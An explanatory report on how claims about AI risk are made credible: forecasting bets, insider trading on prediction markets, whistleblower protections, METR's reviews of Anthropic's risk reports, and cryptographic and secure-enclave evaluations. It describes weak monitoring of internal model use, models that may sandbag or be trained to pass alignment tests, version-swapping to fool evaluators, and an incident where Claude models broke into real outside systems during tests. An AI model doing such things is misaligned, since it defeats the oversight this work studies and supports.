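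Colbourn had already taken a larger bet. The other party, a donor who describes the bet in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, put the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million and wanted to win money for animal welfare. Colbourn had put the chance of doom at about 90% once artificial general intelligence arrives. He also valued the publicity, and wrote under the post that he wanted "to show how serious I am about this." €10,000 is enough to show that he was serious, but his interest in publicity makes it harder to infer his exact probability from the odds.

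Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the years they expect to have left. Some pessimists may be less sure than they sound, but they also have good reasons not to borrow. They would have to repay the money if they were wrong, and most lenders want collateral. A pessimist who sets money aside to guarantee repayment can't spend it before the end, which defeats the purpose of borrowing.

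### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet on a question that both could live to see answered. Christiano set out their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He put the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a less than 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. Instead of money, they staked what Christiano called epistemic credit, meaning how seriously other people should take each of them.

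Christiano scored the forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, because he had given that twice the probability, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did, because 92% is not much more than 84%. If Yudkowsky's figures were right, it would take about 87 such questions to favour him by 20 to 1, by the method used for the table above. Several readers thought that even doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky was too strong a response to one result, and Christiano agreed that neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

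Google and OpenAI announced in July 2025 that their models had each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Math Olympiad, exactly enough for gold. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which was the hardest. Christiano had published detailed terms for conceding, which appear on the play-money prediction market Manifold under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A company had to choose its system before seeing the problems, keep to the contest's time limits and solve enough problems completely. It could not run a hundred systems and report whichever won, a form of selective reveal. The results appear to meet these terms, so Yudkowsky had the better forecast on gold, though Christiano was right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

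Another contract on almost the same event shows how much the wording matters. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records about $1 million of trading in a Polymarket contract that used two named prizes to decide whether an AI had won gold. In the last trades listed, "yes" sold for a tenth of a cent, presumably because the two companies' results did not satisfy the prizes' rules. Someone who correctly predicted a gold-level score could have lost money on this contract.

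Even a correct forecast may provide little evidence about the larger dispute. Christiano had said a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. A set with one moderately difficult problem would have been more informative.

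Sceptics have made similar bets with money. On 9 April 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu posted *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which offered a bet of up to $1,000 to people who expected artificial general intelligence soon. The two would win if no more than one of a list of milestones, including Olympiad gold and high scores on several standard tests, was reached by the start of 2026. Both had conceded by the end of 2023. A public offer with fixed terms is credible because anyone can accept it, and this one cost the sceptics money. However, it showed only that they had underestimated progress on tests, which is weaker evidence about when machines will match people at most work.

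### Employees who traded on what they knew

Staff at AI companies often have an advantage on questions like these. After the Olympiad, Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that people at a leading company usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, although this result had surprised many of his colleagues. Prediction markets now let these staff profit from what they know.

OpenAI fired an employee after concluding that they had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The company did not name the employee. Gizmodo also described 13 new accounts that bet $309,486 on Polymarket, a market that takes bets in cryptocurrency, shortly before OpenAI launched a web browser. New accounts, large bets and good timing are suspicious, but they don't show who owned the accounts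 or whether the owners worked at OpenAI.

The best-documented case comes from an AI company but concerns search rankings. On 27 May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, under the name AlphaRaccoon, by betting on Google's yearly list of popular searches. NICE Actimize's *Prediction Markets, Inside Information and the CFTC* recounts the allegation that he looked up the expected rankings in internal tools on 15 October and 27 November 2025. Google published the list on 4 December.

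The Next Web (2026) reports that Spagnuolo bet nearly $1 million against one celebrity finishing top and more than $600,000 against Pope Leo XIV. He also backed the eventual winner, the singer D4vd, when the price implied almost no chance. These allegations still await trial, and by July 2026 his lawyers were preparing to contest them. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* calls the allegations novel. The case may also clarify how far US law applies to trading abroad, since Spagnuolo lived in Switzerland.

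Prosecutors say that he violated Regulation 180.1, the federal rule against fraud in commodity markets, by using Google's confidential information in breach of his duties to the company. Google's policies required staff to keep such data secret, and he had completed training on them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, filed a civil complaint the same day. It seeks repayment, fines and a trading ban, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges Google Employee With Insider Trading In Search Result-Related Event Contracts* (2026). An employee who bet on an unreleased AI model after making a similar promise of secrecy would probably face the same argument.

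Platforms can impose their own penalties. Kalshi, a US exchange, found that a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had traded about $4,000 on markets about the star's videos with almost perfect success. It suspended him for two years and fined him $20,000, and his employer dismissed him, as Fortune (2026) reported. By June 2026 Kalshi was also asking traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they worked, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026).

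The platforms' leaders disagree about how welcome insiders are. Polymarket's chief executive has praised markets for rewarding people who reveal what they know. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues in Stephanie (2026), *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, that transparent trading helps to expose insiders. If he is right, informed employees who fear dismissal will stay away, and prices will reflect less of what they know.

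Insider trades can inform the public even when they breach a duty, but in these cases the public gained very little. At best, alert traders got early notice of a web browser and of a list that Google was about to publish anyway, while the people on the other side of the bets lost money. An employee who knew that a model was dangerous would have more important information, but nobody could learn from a price what the danger was, and the employee would have strong reason to disguise the purchases.

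A bet can also alert the wrong people. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes how insiders' bets reveal military plans to anyone who watches the prices. In one case, a US special-forces soldier allegedly made about $400,000 from knowledge of an operation. Attackers who saw a bet on an undisclosed weakness in widely used encryption could similarly infer that there was a weakness to look for.

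An AI company might avoid the breach of duty by betting its own money on its own claims. US commodities law generally lets traders use their own information. A farmer, for example, can inspect a crop and then sell futures on it. But few people would want to bet against a company about its own model, and if the bet were on something the company controls, such as a release date, it could choose the outcome that wins.

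## From insiders' word to outside examiners, 2018 to 2026

Most people with private claims about AI have asked the public to trust their expertise or position, without betting on the claims or sealing them. Since 2025, some AI companies have also let outsiders see part of the evidence and publish their judgment of it.

### Research behind closed doors

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian group that studies how to keep highly capable AI under control, made its research private by default. Its director, Nate Soares, explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that staff would release a result only if they explicitly decided to, usually because they expected the release to make AI safer.

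One reason was that MIRI's attempt to understand intelligent systems well enough to make them safe might also help somebody build a dangerous one sooner. Soares also wanted researchers to follow an idea without stopping to ask whether it would be safe to share. He suggested that isolation had often helped scientists at an early stage, because they did not have to keep translating new thoughts into other people's terms.

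Larks, the pseudonymous author of a yearly comparison of AI safety charities, objected on donors' behalf that outsiders could no longer judge the work. Donors had MIRI's older papers and their opinion of its staff to go on, but a productive group and an idle one would have looked much the same to them. This put them roughly in the position of Arrow's buyer, who has to value a secret by the average of its class.

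In December 2020 MIRI announced that this private research had largely failed, and that its leaders had too little hope for it to remain their main effort. The admission was credible because it was against MIRI's interest. But for the previous two years donors had no independent way to find out that the work was going badly. Hashes of MIRI's internal papers would not have shown them whether the work was any good, though a confidential review by outside specialists might have.

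### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Staff could not disclose it themselves because they had signed broad confidentiality agreements. Whistleblower laws gave them little help because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

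The signers asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected, and not to punish staff who made confidential information about risk public after other ways of raising concerns had failed.

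The letter described no particular danger, so readers could not check whether the signers' fears were justified. One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already given better evidence. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an exit agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away. Few people would risk that much over a danger they did not believe in, so his refusal was a costly signal in Spence's sense. It is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

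### What whistleblowers may now disclose

California's SB 53 has protected some of these disclosures since January 2026. A developer of the largest models may not use a contract or company rule to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The biggest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

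These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who discovers something alarming has to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect reports of suspected violations of the law. One of these, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report such a violation.

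The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report inside the company or to an authority. It normally protects people who go public only if an earlier report produced no proper response within about three months, or if they have good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public.

Under all these rules, an employee usually discloses the secret to an official, and the public learns something only if the official acts. None of the rules lets an employee publish an unreleased model's test results just because readers want to see them.

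Whistleblowers also cannot back up a reassuring claim. If staff can complain safely, an absence of complaints is some evidence that nothing is badly wrong, by the reasoning Grossman applied to apple sellers who could disclose at no cost. But complaints to officials are confidential, so outsiders rarely know whether there have been any.

### How much insiders' expectations are worth

Employees can also say what they expect without disclosing anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two surveys from August 2026 in *The AI expectations gap* (2026). Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

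That agreement makes the gap harder to explain by secret abilities. If staff had seen an unreleased model do remarkable things and answered accordingly, they should have rated present AI much higher than the public did. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Staff may have good private evidence about that, since they see training results and spending plans early. But people who expect AI to transform science are also more likely to join an AI company, and many staff own shares in their employer. They also talk to each other all day, so several hundred similar answers from them are much weaker evidence than several hundred independent opinions.

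Suppose there was a 90% chance that staff would be this optimistic if such a discovery is coming by 2030, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a reader's estimate of the discovery's probability from 40% to 50%. These figures are guesses, but a much larger ratio is hard to defend because enthusiastic staff would probably have given similar answers even if no discovery were coming.

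A sudden change in the staff's answers would be more informative than the answers in any single survey. The workforce, its stockholdings and its culture change slowly, so if expectations jumped between two surveys a few months apart, a likely cause would be something the staff had seen. Rivals could draw the same conclusion, which gives a company a reason not to publish repeated survey results.

Anthropic has also used its employees' opinions as evidence of safety. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had shown METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, unpublished material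 for the review.

METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how difficult it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted it because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests.

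A company can also point to cautious decisions that were commercially costly. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic by listing several, including strong safeguards against biological misuse, a delay to a model called Mythos and support for SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these were costly but thought other considerations had forced several of the decisions. By Spence's test, the support for SB 53 is probably the best signal of the three, because a careless company would have to change more to comply with the law. That support suggests that Anthropic takes safety more seriously than some rivals do, but it doesn't show how dangerous a given model is.

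### Examiners inside the companies

An examiner is an outside person or body that sees secret information and reports on it. METR did this in October 2025, when it agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low. In February and March 2026 it examined four companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

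In September 2026 Amodei promised to go further and give examiners continuing access much like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this should let examiners watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people who make them. They could then check whether the company is keeping its promises, which is very difficult from documents the company has selected.

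Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work on these terms. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

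OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It chose METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

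These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what examiners could publish. The companies feared that examiners would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having company employees watch examiners work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observation might protect secrets, but employees worried about safety may be less frank with an examiner when a colleague is watching.

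### METR's review of the claim that risk was low

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the fear is that such a model could contribute to a catastrophe if it is doing important work.

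Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how many judgments the word "low" summarises. Its argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably could not do much harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. No program could check an argument like this, because nearly every claim in it is an informed opinion about mixed evidence.

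Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026 was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to give the models acceptable aims.

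This makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds. If a model is safe mostly because it can't do enough damage, each more capable successor is less safe, and Anthropic trains new models every few months. The risk report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow. An outsider who read in October that an examiner had confirmed the low risk should therefore have been careful about applying that finding to the following spring's models.

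Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, so its report of low risk should reassure a sceptic only a little. METR's agreement rested partly on its wider knowledge of what such models can do.

The most useful passages for outsiders concern evidence they still cannot see. METR had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of what its models do inside the company was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still does not know what the examples were or how much weaker the monitoring is, but it now knows that the omitted evidence made the monitoring look worse, which Anthropic's own publication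 had not made clear.

This review was done under an older, more restrictive arrangement. METR saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it entirely. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes in response to its comments without altering their conclusions. Readers have only METR's word for this, but if Anthropic had been using its veto to protect its image, it would probably not have allowed those criticisms to be published.

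### More access and more redactions

On 5 November METR published two reports based on much deeper access. The first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research too much for people to manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

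METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own work. Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

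| Arrangement | What the examiner sees | What the company can do to the published findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact them. It did neither. |
| METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information. It removed most of the most informative evidence. |
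| METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The public therefore saw the whole October review, although Anthropic had more power over it. The likely explanation is that METR had seen less. The evidence that best shows how fast a company is progressing is also what its competitors most want, so an examiner with deeper access will usually have more to leave out. Deeper access may make the examiner's conclusion more reliable but harder for the public to check.

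METR at least had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they don't know how a different expert would have interpreted it. METR admitted that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

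### What the public has to trust

An examiner replaces trust in the company with trust in somebody else. Suppose an examiner would confirm a true claim of low risk 90% of the time. If the risk is actually high, the examiner overlooks the danger with probability m, and after noticing it gives a false all-clear with probability s, perhaps for fear of losing access. The chance of an all-clear despite high risk is then

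m + (1 − m) × s

With m at 30% and s at zero, the all-clear has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a reader who was 80% confident that the risk was low should become about 92% confident. If s is 20%, the ratio falls to about 2 and the reader's confidence should rise only to 89%. If the examiner also overlooks danger 60% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.3 and confidence should rise to 84%. An honest examiner with poor tests can therefore be less useful than a slightly timid one with good tests.

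Better access and expertise reduce m. One way to get expertise is to hire people from the companies. In September 2026, Benton announced a move from Anthropic to METR in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). A former insider knows where problems are likely to be, but may also have friends among the people under examination. Benton left convinced that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety, which does not suggest much reluctance to criticise.

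Even excellent staff lack established tests to apply. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because they do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. She therefore wants the evidence to be public where possible, so that more researchers can argue about it and develop standards. An accountant's opinion is useful partly because other accountants would apply the same rules to the same books, but METR does not yet have such rules to base its opinion on.

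The main worry about outside examiners is that companies choose them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size, and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

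That last point shows why the comparison with banks is weak. Bank supervisors keep most of their findings secret, and the public tolerates this because the supervisors have legal power to make a bank change course. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so publication is its main source of influence, and every redaction matters more than it would for a regulator.

Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate, but it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself has said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client. But both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and Accenture will not want AI companies to see it as a difficult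 examiner.

Criticism from an examiner with these ties is more informative than praise, because the ties make praise more likely. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring therefore deserve more weight than its agreement that the risk was low. The arrangement has barely been tested under pressure, since METR has so far agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions. Nobody yet knows what would happen if an examiner wanted to announce, just before an important launch, that the risk was high.

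Despite these weaknesses, examiners can assess claims that no other method can. A hash can fix the date of a risk report and a zero-knowledge proof can confirm a calculation in it, but only an examiner can judge whether 16 employees were a sensible group to ask or whether the company has overlooked a threat. Examiners can read the files, question the staff and request information that nobody thought to include.

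Preparing for an examiner can itself uncover mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The company had apparently believed its first account, so proof that it was being honest would not have revealed the error.

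Several changes would make examiners' findings easier to trust. Secure hardware that runs tests without exposing the model could reduce the number of secrets examiners learn, and funding from a common pool would make a harsh report less likely to lose an examiner its next contract. An examiner could also publish a salted hash of each unredacted report. If the redacted passages came out years later, readers could confirm that they were the original ones and judge whether the company had removed them to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

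## Proving facts about a hidden model, 2023 to 2026

An examiner inside a company learns many of its secrets, and the company may learn how the examiner's tests work. Researchers have looked for ways for both sides to reveal less while settling narrower questions: what score a model got on a test, which model wrote a reply, or how a company trained a model. They aim to keep the model's weights secret. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model.

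### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define a "mutual privacy problem" between a model's owner, M, and an outside evaluator, E. P is the information each side wants to hide from the other, and R is the information each side needs from the other. The problem exists when

Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅

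This means that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide, and the owner needs something the evaluator wants to hide.

The model's owner will want to protect the weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and any design and training details that competitors could copy. An evaluator may need some of those details to interpret a result, since a clever answer is less impressive if the training data contained it. Evaluators need to keep their test questions private because a company that sees them can train its next model on them. But the company has good reason to ask what an evaluator plans to run on its model, if only to make sure that nobody copies the weights.

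The owner may also hide which version of a model it is running. It could give evaluators a cautious version and customers a more useful one, so the test result would not apply to the version customers use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. This prevents swapping only if the owner cannot attach the same identifier to a different model, so the identifier should be a cryptographic commitment to the weights.

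### Tests with hashed answers

Anyone can use a published test to check a model, but a published test about biological weapons would also reveal the answers. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing the questions in plain text but only hashes of the answers.

Several experts write questions that have short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical. They hash each answer, using the question as the salt, and send the questions and hashes to an organiser. The organiser then sends each expert the other experts' questions to answer and hash in the same way. The organiser publishes only the questions on which enough experts produced the same hash, and never sees an answer. A company can put the questions to its model, hash each reply and check whether it matches the experts' hash. A correct reply with one character out of place will not match, so the method does not work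 for questions that need an explanation.

The salt cannot be secret here, because everyone has to be able to compute the hash, so it only forces an attacker to start again on each question. An attacker can find a yes-or-no answer in two attempts at most. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function. At one setting, each hash takes a processor core about a minute, so trying 10,000 chemical names would take one core a week, or 1,000 rented cores ten minutes.

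A mediocre model can shorten the search. If a model names the right chemical on only 2% of attempts, its user would normally have no way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. By checking each answer against the hash, the user has an 87% chance of finding and confirming the right one within 100 attempts, which take under two hours on one core. Bricman replies that such a model arguably had some of the knowledge already. That is true, but the user needs the published hash to identify the right answer.

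The questions can also be dangerous. Readers can learn from a detailed question about one step in making a pathogen more infectious that the step matters, even if they never see the answer. Test writers could hide such questions among many less relevant ones, but some questions would be unsafe to publish even then.

Hashed answers also do little to convince outsiders of a company's score, because the company runs the test and reports the result itself. It could support a high score by publishing its answers, but that would defeat the purpose of hashing them. Even then, it could not support a low score, because a model can give a wrong answer when it knows the right one. Bricman acknowledges that the protocol has no protection against this.

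### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden model wrote a particular reply. The company first publishes a commitment C to the model's weights. For each reply, it then proves that

there are weights w, known to the prover, for which commit(w) = C and model(w, prompt) = reply

The user already has the prompt and the reply, and learns nothing more about the weights. But the company usually has to disclose the model's architecture, because the verifier needs to know which calculation to check.

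Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes billions of multiplications, which made the proofs very slow. Researchers built working systems despite this. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) adapted a DeepSeek model for such proofs, and Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues covered all the tokens in a reply in *DeepProve* (2026). But in February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were still thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

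On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a much faster prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic staff built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick uses only about 17 billion weights for each token, and FlashProve saves time by proving only the computation that uses those weights.

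FlashProve works in two phases (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The company first computes the commitment, which takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. It then answers requests as usual and proves them later in batches. The table compares FlashProve's speed with some earlier figures.

| Model | Weights | Reported time to prove 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, 2025 | 8 billion | 42 hours on one processor core |
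| Llama 4 Maverick, before FlashProve | 400 billion | 14.3 hours |
| Gemma 4 31B, August 2026 | 31 billion | 19 seconds on one H100 chip |
| Llama 4 Maverick with FlashProve | 400 billion | 9 seconds on one H100 chip, in batches of 24 requests |

The earlier Maverick figure comes from Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. The Llama-3 and Gemma times follow from speeds in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which warns against comparing the two because the hardware and conditions differ so much. The Gemma figure comes from a company called Attestable, which by mid-August had not released anything that would let others repeat the measurement. Anthropic published FlashProve's code, so its figures are easier to check. FlashProve is much slower when it handles one request at a time, taking about a minute per 1,000 tokens.

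A proof for 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 MB, and a verifier can check it without the weights in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. These speeds are practical for an important test. A company could prove its model's replies to 500 questions in about 80 minutes on one chip, and an evaluator could check them in under two and a half hours.

Proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model, so proving every reply would be far too expensive. A company could instead prove one reply in a thousand, which would add less than 10% to its chip time. Customers or a regulator would have to choose those replies at random after the company had sent them. If the company had secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, 100 such checks would have only a 0.6% chance of catching none of them.

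*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies random checking within a single reply. The company commits to the whole calculation, then reveals only randomly chosen parts of it. This is much faster than a full zero-knowledge proof, but a small deviation is more likely to go undetected.

FlashProve's most serious practical limit is its cap of 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly two pages of text. An exam question fits within that cap, but an hours-long test of whether a model can break into a computer network does not, and the longer test may be better evidence of danger. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

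Errors in the software could also undermine the proofs. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the FlashProve team used Lean to prove that its protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the faster everyday verifier on every test proof. But the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. The program that generates the proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in that program should not make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights.

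Proofs of identity would be useful well before computing one for every reply becomes practical. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that they would let an auditor or user check whether the running model is the one that outsiders tested. They would also help a company detect an employee or intruder who had tampered with its model. But they don't cover everything that affects a model's behaviour. The same weights can behave quite differently with different hidden instructions, or without the filters that block dangerous replies, so an evaluator has to check the instructions and filters separately.

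### Tests inside secure hardware

A company using FlashProve still has to read the evaluator's questions. Secure hardware can hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the company at the same time. It relies on an enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read, even if the computer's owner tries. A test in an enclave has five steps:

1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may release.
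2. The chip loads the program into the enclave, computes its hash and signs the hash with a secret key.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program they agreed on. This step is remote attestation.
4. The company sends its weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The program runs the test and releases the agreed result, such as a score.

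If either side alters the program, its hash changes and the other side can refuse to send anything. The result can still leak information about the test. Bricman points out that someone who learns only a total score can change one answer, run the test again and see whether the total falls. The two sides therefore need to limit the number of runs as well as the size of the output.

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined, which makes software for working with data that its users cannot see, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the test, which ran in the secure enclave of an Nvidia H100 chip. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied biology questions from a dataset called CAMEL-bio. Both the model and the questions were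 already public, so the pilot showed that the procedure could work but not that either side would trust it with a real secret. Harack (2026) wrote in *AI Verification* that companies and institutes could already apply the approach at scale, but a test of GPT-2 cannot establish that.

Google DeepMind ran a more convincing trial in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outsiders tested one of Google's own models without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the testers as AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They used unpublished questions from the institute and from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests.

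This time both sides had real secrets, but the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was a small one from 2025 and worth much less to competitors than Google's best. The enclaves also ran in Google's own cloud, so the testers had to trust hardware owned by the company they were testing. According to noze, Nvidia's stated protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. The owner of a data centre is best placed to carry them out.

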